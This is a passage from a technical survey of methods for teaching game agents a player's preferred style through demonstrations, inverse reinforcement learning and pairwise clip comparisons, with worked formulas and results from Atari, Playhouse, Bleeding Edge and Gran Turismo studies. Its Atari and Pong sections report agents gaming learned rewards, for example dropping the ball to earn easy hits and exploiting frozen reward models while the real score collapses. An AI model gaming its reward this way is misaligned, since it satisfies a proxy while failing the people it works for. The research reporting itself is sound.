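where Q_R is the return, under R, from taking an action and then continuing as the player would. Unfortunately, a great many functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because it makes all actions equally good. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless causes of this ambiguity from the serious one. A constant reward explains any behaviour, so a program can simply exclude it. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, changes only the units. The serious case is a recording that fits two rewards which would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

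In the trophy game, the user demonstrates the six-step route across the open floor. If the program already assumes that the user wants distance from the wall, the recording narrows the bonus for each step in the open to the range worked out earlier, about 0.70 to 2.22. But if the open floor is also brightly lit and the strip beside the wall is in shadow, a bonus of the same size for each step in the light explains the recording equally well. When the next level has a lamp on the wall, an agent rewarded for distance stays away from the wall, while an agent rewarded for light moves along it.

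A second recording, made in a level where light and open floor don't coincide, would settle the question. Amin and Singh developed this idea with the example of a player on a grid who always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x has value, or perhaps square y has a smaller value and the player passes through it when that adds no steps. An experimenter who moves the walls and watches again can learn that the player prefers y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows that y matters and roughly how much. A single maze gives poor estimates. In simulations with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best single-maze method misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

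*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that when a player's choices are partly random, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the player's reward up to a constant. A game studio can easily build levels that differ enough, but the user then has to play them all.

The inference also depends on an assumption about how the player chooses actions. For instance, if the program assumes perfect play, it has to treat every accidental bump as something the user wanted. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far a real player can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

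*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's true reward, even if the program never identifies that reward. This is good enough for an agent that will play the levels in which the user recorded demonstrations, but it doesn't help a user who wants to adjust the agent's behaviour. *UBCL* (2025), which proposes a way to train agents with controllable behaviour, notes that agents remain hard to control when their reward is inferred from human play. The learned reward function may have no separate setting for aggression, for example.

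### When recordings suit a style preference

Recordings of play capture habits that nobody thought to describe. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as its main argument for imitation, arguing that score-driven methods treat style as secondary to success. *Pixels to Play* (2025), which describes an agent trained to imitate recorded play in many 3D games, adds that agents trained by reinforcement learning often play very differently from people. Demonstrations therefore suit cases where the user can play in the desired style, does so consistently, and shows it in ordinary play. They also show the task and the style together, so the user doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each.

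Many users can't play well enough to show an agent the play they want. An agent that copies a clean but slow driver will also be slow, and probably less clean. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, tried to solve this problem in Lunar Lander, where the player has to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The controls are so awkward that most people can't give a good demonstration. The researchers first trained four simple behaviours: steadying the craft, drifting left, drifting right and cutting the engines. At each point in a demonstration, the user saw short previews of each behaviour and picked the best. Eight of these demonstrations took about 15 minutes in total and were enough to train an agent that landed in over 90% of episodes.

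An agent trained from comparisons of randomly chosen clips succeeded in only one of three runs, and DAgger often produced crash landings. However, the researchers gave each of these alternatives 15 minutes of human time and didn't count the hour they spent defining the four behaviours. The method also addresses skill more than style, since the user can only combine behaviours the agent already has.

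*Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (2025) deals more directly with a player who has a style but not much skill. Its method, MPPO, mixes the demonstrator's recordings into the data for reinforcement learning, so the agent gets better at the game while still playing much like the demonstrator. The method needs a reward for the task, which most games can supply, but not one for the style.

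Recordings from several people, or from one person in different moods, can also conflict. Suppose half the recorded players pass a slow car on the left, with the steering at −0.6, and half pass on the right, at +0.6. A network trained to predict a single steering value with the least squared error will predict the average, 0, and the agent will drive into the back of the car. If the network instead predicts a probability for each steering position, the agent avoids the crash but passes on a random side each time. The user can't choose the side with either network.

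Demonstrations are least useful when the user wants the agent to avoid something. If a player never enters the swamp in any recording, they may be avoiding it or may have had no reason to go there. A cloned agent that reaches the swamp's edge has no example of turning back. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves the swamp's value unknown, like that of the lava missing from the robot's test maps. Recording a visit doesn't help, since a cloned agent would copy it. The user needs some way to mark behaviour as bad, which a demonstration alone doesn't provide.

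### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

One answer is to use the recordings as a starting point and then let the user judge what the agent does. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine Atari games. The agent never received the game's score. Training went as follows:

1. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them.
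2. The agent played, and an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. A reward model learned to predict the annotator's choices.
4. The agent trained on the reward model's output for 50 million steps, while the annotator went on comparing new clips and the reward model went on learning from them. The demonstrations stayed in the training data throughout.

In most runs, a simulated user annotated the clips, preferring whichever earned more of the game's real score, so the researchers could check the result against a known standard. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour.

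By the paper's headline count, about 1,000 comparisons were enough for the combination to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The clearest failure was Private Eye, where comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the program also generated extra ones that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's. Demonstrations mattered most in games that need long exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on comparisons alone never did anything worth preferring, so it made no progress.

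With the combination, an agent can outscore the expert who demonstrated the game. The expert averaged −8 in Pong and 641 in Enduro, a racing game, while the trained agents reached about 19 and 1,200. More often, the agent scored well below the expert. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached about 3,000 against the expert's 33,220. Poor demonstrations could also lower an agent's score, and in Enduro, agents did better without them.

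Human annotators usually did about as well as the simulated user, but clearly worse in three games. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the paddle hit the ball over clips that scored points. The agent then sometimes let the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. A user with a style preference may reasonably disagree with the game's score, but nobody wanted the agent to drop the ball. The annotator had rewarded hits as a sign of good play, and the agent learned to get hits without playing well.

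The researchers also tested whether a finished reward model could be reused. They froze the model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent engaged in reward hacking by exploiting flaws in the learned reward. The model's output kept rising while the real score collapsed, even though the same model had supported good play in the original run.

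This probably happens because the annotator judged only what the earlier agent did. A new agent explores differently and reaches behaviour that no comparison covers, where the reward model's output is unreliable. When the annotator keeps working during training, an exploit soon appears in the clips, and the annotator can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. So a user who has taught a reward model "clean racing" can't count on reusing it to train next year's agent without checking new clips.

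### Tasks that have no score

Atari games have a score that researchers can hide from the agent and then use to check its performance, but DeepMind's Playhouse project had no score. The Playhouse is a simulated 3D house in which one player, the setter, makes requests such as "put the cup down near me", and another, the solver, carries them out. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that a written reward would have to cover every way of phrasing a request and every acceptable way of fulfilling it.

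DeepMind's team first trained an agent to imitate recordings of people playing both roles. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) describes this phase as essential, because an untrained agent moves at random and talks nonsense, giving a human judge nothing to assess. People then played with the trained agent, and raters watched the recordings and made about 5.1 million marks showing where it made progress or went wrong. The raters didn't compare separate clips, because two open-ended sessions with different rooms and requests have too little in common.

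From these marks, a reward model learned a utility U, a number for how well the session had gone up to each moment. The reward for a step was the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

where x_t is everything the agent has seen and heard up to step t. Over a whole session, the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one. An agent that picks up a block and drops it again should therefore gain nothing overall. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the final utility isn't reset to zero, so the total depends on how the session ends and the reward can define the task.

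The last stage trained the cloned agent further with reinforcement learning on this reward. Cloning continued during this stage, which kept the agent's behaviour close to that of people. In live five-minute sessions, people judged the agent successful in 89% of interactions, which was 92% of the success rate of human players in the same role. It did significantly better than the agent trained only by imitation, and it finished faster. Another group of agents, trained on hand-written rewards for six test tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly on requests from people.

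Repeating the cycle improved the agent further. When asked to build a tower, the cloned agent succeeded 28% of the time. One round of judgements and training raised this to 57%, and a second raised it to 72%, above the human players' 61%. But each round used more than 50,000 new sessions, and the test covered only tower-building requests.

The Playhouse shows that human judgement can replace a score in a rich 3D world, but it took more judgements than any single user could provide. The raters also marked progress towards the requested goal, so the agent learned to do what people asked more than to do it in a particular way. The researchers warn that such marks may produce short-sighted agents. If raters usually mark an action as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

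### Selecting one behaviour from many

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2024) addresses a situation much closer to the one a designer faces. The agent has learned from thousands of players who do different things, and the designer wants only one of those behaviors. The experiments used Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox. At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three jump pads, which launch them into the main arena. The goal was to make the agent always take the same pad.

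Training followed the sequence that developers use for chatbots. A network of 103 million parameters first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary matches, taking only the screen image as input and producing the full set of controller actions. In 1,000 attempts on the island, it reached a pad 56% of the time, while an agent acting at random never did. It went to all three pads, with a bias towards the middle one, as human players do.

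The researchers then trained the agent further on 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, all using the same character. It now reached a pad 89% of the time and divided its visits more evenly among the pads. An agent trained on the 300 recordings alone failed about twice as often, and if it missed the pad, it kept running into the wall behind. The agent with general training sometimes turned round and tried again, although none of the 300 recordings showed this. The broader training data had supplied some of the examples of recovery that Ross and colleagues had to collect through DAgger.

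Neither stage included a preference between pads. To add one, the agent played 2,400 more episodes, and a simulated user ranked those that reached the chosen pad first, then those that reached any other pad, then those that reached none, with quicker runs ahead of slower ones. The reward model was built on the agent's network, so it started with what the agent had already learned about the game's images. After training on about 100 comparisons, its rankings matched the simulated user's on more than 90% of pairs it hadn't seen. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many comparisons in less than an hour.

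Reinforcement learning on this reward took about a day of play. It worked well for the left pad, where even the reward models trained on 100 comparisons produced agents that went left consistently. The success rate for the right pad was only about 40% after the same amount of training, because of the earlier training on selected recordings. Of the runs that had reached the right pad, only 1% began at the starting points on the right-hand side. Half the episodes started from those points, and the agent hardly ever did what the reward model rewarded in them, so it had little to learn from.

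Adding an imitation step before reinforcement learning fixed this. The agent imitated the best fifth of its own recorded runs, as ranked by the reward model, so the wanted behaviour occurred often enough for training to strengthen it. With this step and the reward models trained on the most comparisons, the final agents reached the chosen pad, left or right, in nearly every episode. Those reward models used about 500,000 comparisons, but these were all the possible pairs among 1,000 runs, which a program can label without human effort.

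The result is encouraging for designers with access to a large archive of play, but it is weaker evidence about style. The choice of pad concerns where the agent goes rather than how it plays, the test lasted about ten seconds, and the simulated user never made a mistake or changed its mind. The trouble with the right pad probably applies more generally, because judgements can only select behaviour that the agent sometimes shows, and a small set of tidy demonstrations can remove the variety the user wants to choose from.

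### What has changed since

Newer methods change less of the agent. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) adjusts only an imitation-trained Minecraft agent's internal representation of the goal, using preferences between trajectories. One base agent could then serve many users, with a small file storing each user's goal representation. The tests cover Minecraft skills, though, and it is less clear whether a goal representation can also capture a playing style.

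Research on road driving provides more evidence on whether to copy a style or reinforce it. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) started with a model that plans a car's path and tuned it on recordings of aggressive drivers. Copying and reinforcement learning both made its plans more aggressive. On a separate test of normal driving, copying raised the average error of the plans from 1.04 to 1.23, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.91. The closest of the model's several plans got worse under both methods, so both lost some accuracy on normal driving, but reinforcement learning lost less.

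The larger change is that recordings can now come with labels. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) provides play from 21 big-budget games and automatically labels each stretch at three levels: the immediate operation, the current goal and the long-term strategy. Labels make mixed data much less of a problem, because the network learns which behaviour goes with which description, and the user can then ask for a particular behaviour without retraining. These labels mostly cover what the player is doing, so a user who wants the agent to play carefully or boisterously would need labels for style too.

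*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) produces demonstrations without human players. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes software, receives a description of a skill and builds a game to practise it in. It also writes a teacher program that plays using the exact positions of everything in the game, and a checker that rejects runs in which the teacher fails or does something prohibited, such as falling or reaching the wrong target. The remaining runs become the demonstrations, which the student agent learns to copy using only the screen image and a written instruction.

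If a coding agent writes a program to play the demonstrations, the user doesn't need to play well, and the program can supply as many consistent recordings as the student needs. But the coding agent must first express the wanted behaviour as a program. That is feasible for "reach the red door without falling". When people can recognise a style but can't define it, programming it runs into the same difficulty that demonstrations were meant to avoid.

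## Asking the user to compare clips of play

Many users can't define the style of play they want or demonstrate it themselves, but they can watch two short clips and pick the one closer to it. They can also use a comparison to mark behavior as unwanted. If one clip shows the agent wading into a swamp and the other shows it walking around, picking the second counts against entering the swamp.

Training follows the same loop as in Microsoft Research's wall task and the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. The user picks the better of two clips, and a reward model learns to give the picked clips a higher total reward. The agent trains on the reward model's output, and the program cuts new clips from the agent's latest play. Many systems also accept "equally good" and "can't tell" as answers. The user answers a few dozen to a few thousand questions, and the reward model supplies a reward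 for each of the millions of training steps.

### Turning choices into rewards

The program needs a rule that connects the reward model's numbers to a person's choices. Most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B, the chance that the user prefers A is

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If two clips have predicted returns of 2 and 1, the model gives a 73% chance that the user prefers the first. The chance is 50% if the returns are equal and 99.3% if the first clip's return is higher by 5.

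Training adjusts the reward model to make the user's actual answers as likely as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(the clip the user picked)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the user picks the first clip, as the model predicted, and 1.31 if the user picks the second. An unexpected answer therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one.

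The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so comparing clips of equal length can't determine the reward's zero point. In the trophy game, adding 3 to the reward for every step wouldn't change any of these comparisons. But an ordinary step would then earn +2, and standing still forever would give a return of 20, compared with 14.9 for the short route to the trophy. A reward model could therefore match all the user's answers and still produce an agent that never finishes the game.

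### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the loop could train deep neural networks on complex tasks. Earlier systems had worked only with hand-coded features or on much simpler tasks. The approach later became a standard way to train chatbots, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and hired raters typically took three to five seconds to answer. On simulated robots, agents trained with 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. The researchers hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because an early end can reveal that something went wrong. This also removed the zero-point problem, since the game became one endless episode for the agent.

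Seven Atari games were harder, and agents trained on 5,500 human answers per game improved substantially in most of them but often did worse than agents trained on the score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human answers did better than agents trained on the score with the same algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one.

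The researchers also taught agents behaviours that no existing reward described, comparing the clips themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly level with them for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it. Driving this way is close to a style preference, but the only evidence of success is the researchers' own description and videos.

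Collecting answers only at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and captured only part of the goal. Ibarz and colleagues later saw similar failures with frozen reward models, so the user has to stay available while the agent trains.

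### Measuring agreement with the user

Comparisons can also test a reward function that someone has written by hand. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) for this purpose. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, the program ranks the same pairs by their returns under the reward function, and TAC measures how well the two rankings agree:

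TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. With 8 agreements, 2 disagreements and no ties, TAC is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. TAC ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

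The calculation needs no training run, so a designer can test new weights in moments. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if the trajectories start from the same situations.

TAC, however, weights every pair equally. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward function on one of the six pairs that these four options form. TAC is still 0.67, although that one pair decides whether the car takes an unacceptable risk.

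*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested whether the score helps people write rewards. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward to match the preferences of an expert, who was one of the researchers and had compared 148 pairs of clips. The practitioners watched 15 of the pairs. Each time they changed a weight, they all saw the new returns for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the TAC score.

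Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen TAC, and in 20% when the designer had not. Designers with TAC also reported about 30% less workload, though they adjusted the weights nearly as often as the others, 44 times on average compared with 50.

Without TAC, four of the five designers produced agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth produced one that almost always did. With TAC, three of the six designers produced agents that landed almost every time, and the other three produced agents that landed 60%, 17% and 0% of the time. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the groups were so small that one more success or failure would have changed the p-value a lot.

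A high TAC also didn't guarantee a good agent. One designer's reward had a TAC of 0.68 but never produced a landing on the pad. Another designer's reward and the game's standard reward each had a TAC of 0.62 and produced one every time. This was partly because the expert's answers covered more than landing. For example, the expert preferred a quick crash to a crash after a long hover, because it saved fuel. TAC also measures only how well a reward ranks recorded flights, and a reward can rank them well without helping an agent learn to land.

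### Training the reward model to agree

After seeing how much adjusting the participants still did, the researchers turned TAC into a training objective, so that a program could find the weights. TAC itself is unsuitable because it changes in jumps: a tiny change of weight either reverses the ranking of a pair or does nothing. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the jumps with a smooth curve. For one comparison, the loss is

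loss = 1 − tanh(R_picked − R_rejected)

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the loss stays between 0 and 2.

Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly in how strongly an answer that contradicts the reward model changes the weights. Suppose the model gives the rejected clip a return 5 points higher than the clip the user picked. The cross-entropy loss is about 5 and falls by nearly 1 for each point that training takes off the gap. The Soft-TAC loss is almost 2 and hardly changes as the gap narrows, so the answer has little effect on training. In a toy problem with one wrong answer among five, Soft-TAC steadily raised the learned weight to about 2.3. Under cross-entropy, the wrong answer kept undoing the progress made from the other four.

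Ignoring contrary answers helps when they are slips, but a program can't tell a slip from a sincere answer that strongly contradicts its current reward model. If a user tolerates contact everywhere except in the pit lane, the few answers about the pit lane might have little effect on the reward model. The researchers proved that wrong answers don't change the best solution under Soft-TAC, but the proof assumes an infinitely steep curve, a reward model that can match all the correct answers, and a chance of error below 50% on every pair. Their experiments used the gentler curve in the formula above.

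Cross-entropy can also allow for mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted chance of any answer at 5% or more and the loss at 3 or less. The Soft-TAC experiments compared the new loss with plain cross-entropy, so its advantage might be smaller against a version that allows for mistakes.

That advantage was small outside racing. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of attempts and those trained with cross-entropy in 50%, a difference that chance could explain. On two simulated robots, Soft-TAC did about as well as cross-entropy or somewhat better, but agents trained with either method scored far below those trained on the real reward. On the Hopper robot, for example, they scored about 1,000, compared with 2,540.

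### Fast, aggressive and timid drivers

The racing tests used Gran Turismo 7. The program learned only the reward weights related to the style and left the rest at their defaults.

For the fast driver, the reward had only one weight to learn, on progress along the track, with a default of 1. The researchers recorded 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers and labelled 1,429 pairs automatically, always preferring the shorter lap time. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of about 0.5, because pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly offset the effect of the rest, while Soft-TAC gave about 7. The best lap, averaged over the game's 552 cars, took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward. Soft-TAC's reward also gave the fastest laps on a second track. The two learned rewards had almost the same TAC, 0.97 and 0.965, so the score did not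 predict the seven-second difference between them.

For the aggressive and timid drivers, the program learned two weights, one for a reward for gaining on nearby opponents and one for a penalty for collisions. It learned them from 118 comparisons drawn from 79 races run by an agent that could already drive in several styles. The researchers define aggressive driving as more collisions and more trips off the track, perhaps with more attempts to overtake, and timid driving as keeping a distance. According to the paper's main text, the labels were based on these measures, but the appendix describes experts ranking the videos by eye.

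| Weights | Overtaking reward | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 0 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | near 0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

Both losses moved the weights in the same direction, and Soft-TAC moved them further. The researchers then trained new agents on each reward and had them start last in a field of 20. The next table compares the Soft-TAC agents with agents trained on the default reward. Places are numbered from 0 (first) to 19 (last).

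| Average per race | Aggressive | Default, picked for aggression | Timid | Default, picked for timidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Collisions | 24.1 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Times off the track | 7.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Final place | 16.6 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.0 |

The aggressive and timid agents clearly drove differently. The aggressive agent mainly hit more cars and left the track more often than the default one, but it didn't try to overtake more often or finish higher. This matches the definition used for the labels, but probably not what most players mean by aggressive racing. The timid agent avoided contact but finished lower as a result.

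Driving style varies between policies saved at different points in the same training run, and the researchers reported those that scored best on the measures of the intended style. They did this for every reward function, so the comparison within each style is fair. In the default columns, however, the same reward produced more than twice as many collisions when they selected policies for aggression as when they selected for timidity, so some of the contrast between the aggressive and timid agents must come from this selection.

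The timid reward also had a TAC of about −0.27, which means it contradicted the labels on more than 60% of the pairs. This is probably because the program couldn't change the reward for progress, and the bolder drives in the recordings still earned more in total. The agent learned to drive timidly anyway. A reward function can thus rank whole races wrongly and still push an agent toward the right choice about whether to risk contact.

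The labels in these experiments came from lap times and the researchers' idea of aggression, not from players saying how they wanted the car to drive. The two weights applied to features that a designer had already written. The results show that comparisons can set such weights well enough to produce distinct styles. Learning a player's own idea of clean racing would be a harder test, because the game may have no feature for part of it.

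### Clips that look alike

People can't give a useful answer when they see no difference between the clips. Many programs choose pairs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain, but users tend to find these pairs hard to compare too. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead selects pairs in which the agent visibly moves in a different direction in each clip. On six simulated robot tasks, this method, which also guides the agent's exploration, needed less feedback than five other methods.

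*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the user's "can't tell" answers as data. A neural network maps each clip to a point in an abstract space. Training moves two clips closer together if the user couldn't choose between them and farther apart if the user could. The program then favours new pairs that are about as far apart as pairs the user could judge, and among these it asks about the ones on which its reward models disagree most.

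In tests with a simulated user who skipped unclear pairs, the method had the best average on most of nine robot tasks. It succeeded at turning a dial 78% of the time, compared with 57% for the next best method, but had almost no advantage at inserting a peg. Mu and colleagues also found that people could more easily tell apart the clips it selected.

Avoiding close comparisons is risky when the user is judging style. Clean and slightly rough passes may look almost the same, so a program that shows only obvious contrasts might never find out how much roughness the user accepts. Showing a longer clip or a slow-motion replay would help more than skipping the comparison.

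### What people judge when they compare

The Bradley-Terry formula, as most systems use it, assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, but people often seem to judge something else, such as whether the agent is heading the right way.

Two clips from the trophy game each start four steps from the trophy and last three steps. In clip A the character walks towards the trophy, and in clip B it walks away. Each step has the ordinary reward of −1, so both clips total −3 and the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, though nearly everyone would choose A. If B also passes over a coin worth +1, the formula gives B a 73% chance.

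Another way to score a clip is by regret, which measures how much return the agent's decisions lose compared with the best possible play. Without discounting, the best return from the starting point is −3 + 10 = 7. After clip A, the agent is one step from the trophy and can still get a return of 7, so its regret is 0. After clip B without the coin, the agent is seven steps away and can get only −3 + 4 = 1, so its regret is 6. Using regret in the formula instead of summed reward gives a 99.8% chance that the user prefers A.

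*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward. A program could assume that people choose by regret, but it would then have to recompute the best possible play every time the reward model changed. The researchers instead tried to get people to answer the way a given program assumes they do.

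Participants learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then compared clips of short routes. The first experiment, with about 40 people per group, displayed either the summed reward or the regret of each route next to its clip. Participants' answers shifted strongly towards agreeing with whichever number they saw. In practice, nobody can display these numbers because the program hasn't yet learned the reward.

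The other two methods don't have that problem. In one, ten people per group learned to calculate summed reward or regret themselves before comparing routes. Their answers also shifted strongly towards the measure they had learned. When they moved on to a different game, the training still had an effect for summed reward but not for regret. Regret may have been too tiring to calculate, and the untrained group's answers were already close to it, so training had less room to change them.

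The easiest method changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" led people to judge paths modestly more by summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" led them to judge slightly more by regret, though chance could explain that shift. Reward models learned from answers to either question led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from answers to the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?"

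The wording of the question matters more when chance affects the outcome. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a good decision could end badly. A user comparing racing clips faces the same ambiguity when a driver makes a reckless pass but happens to avoid contact. Asking which driver took less risk would probably teach the reward model something different from asking which pass was cleaner. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test playing styles, and their participants had learned the correct reward beforehand.

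Some methods avoid the problem by showing whole trajectories. If two complete games start from the same state, summed reward and regret rank them identically unless luck affects the results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes this approach, partly because summed reward over short clips doesn't match human judgements. The drawback is that a comparison of whole races doesn't show which corner decided the user's answer. *SP3O* (2026) uses short clips but no reward model, and notes that people may prefer a clip because of the situation in which it ends.

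The right clip length depends on the style of play. A two-second clip can show a dive down the inside, but not a tendency to take more risk on the last lap. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested segment length in Gran Turismo 7, using labels that covered whole races of 2,040 to 12,407 steps. It found that 500-step segments gave about the same TAC as the full race, and that shorter segments matched it less well. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. They chose the shortest length at which people didn't spend most of their time working out what was happening.

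### Disagreement

People also contradict themselves, at least when they score play. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined the scores that 50 people gave continuously while watching agents play Bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The same person gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 steps apart. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores, which was their main reason for using clips in pairs.

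Results can also differ from person to person. On a simulated robot arm called Reacher, the Soft-TAC researchers trained a separate reward model on each of seven people's judgements. Average returns ranged from −13 for one person's model to −48 for another's, although all seven had judged the same task. Some of them probably gave more useful answers than others.

Two users may disagree about which style of play is better, and both be right. If one prefers aggressive racing and the other timid racing, and the program pools their answers, each clip in a pair gets one vote. The loss is then lowest when the reward model gives both clips the same return, so it learns nothing about either style. A program that tailors an agent to one user should therefore keep that user's answers separate, even though this leaves far fewer answers to learn from.

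### Choosing which clips to show

A program that gets few answers should choose its questions well. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed users the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

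A more principled rule picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about the reward. If w stands for the unknown reward weights and H measures uncertainty in bits, then

information gain = H(w) − average of H(w | answer)

where the average runs over the possible answers, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose four sets of weights remain equally plausible, and each predicts the user's answer with certainty. If two predict A and two predict B, the answer provides one bit and leaves only two candidates. A three-to-one split provides 0.81 bits on average, and a pair on which all four agree provides nothing. A pair of nearly identical clips provides nothing either. All four candidates predict a coin toss, so the answer is hard to foresee but doesn't help to tell them apart.

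The calculation requires a large sample of plausible reward functions. Drawing one is easy when the reward function has a handful of weights but difficult when it is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers a way to do it for networks. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose informative pairs in batches, so that people can compare them at the same time and the program doesn't have to wait for an answer after each pair.

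Information gain can still waste questions, because it treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally important. A program might ask several questions about wet tracks in a game where it hardly ever rains. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer define when two reward functions are equivalent, for example when they rank trajectories in the same order. The program then picks the question whose answer should leave the remaining candidate reward functions most alike by that definition. In tests on simulated robots and text, this improved on information gain by up to 85% when the learned reward had to work in a new setting.

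*CRED* (2026) describes a method that creates its own clips for the user to compare. It samples plausible weights, picks a few that differ widely, works out the best behaviour under each, and shows the most informative pair. The user then chooses between behaviours that follow from two different readings of their wishes. The method can also change the environment to make the difference clearer. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), which describes an earlier version, ten simulated users taught the program their rewards within 15 rounds. Compared with the best alternative, the method reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% on a grid and 97% on street maps, but it raised the share of correct decisions by only 5 and 1 percentage points. On the street maps, that share was already about 90% before the first question, so there was little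 left to improve.

Finding the best behaviour for each set of weights is quick on a grid, but in a commercial game each set would need its own training run. An agent that can already play in many styles, like the one that supplied the racing clips, could provide contrasting clips without further training.

Comparisons also combine well with demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a person's demonstrations and sort the features into those the person handled consistently, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The program keeps what it learned about the consistent features, assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and discards its conclusions about the neglected ones. When it then chooses questions by information gain, it focuses on the neglected features without further instruction.

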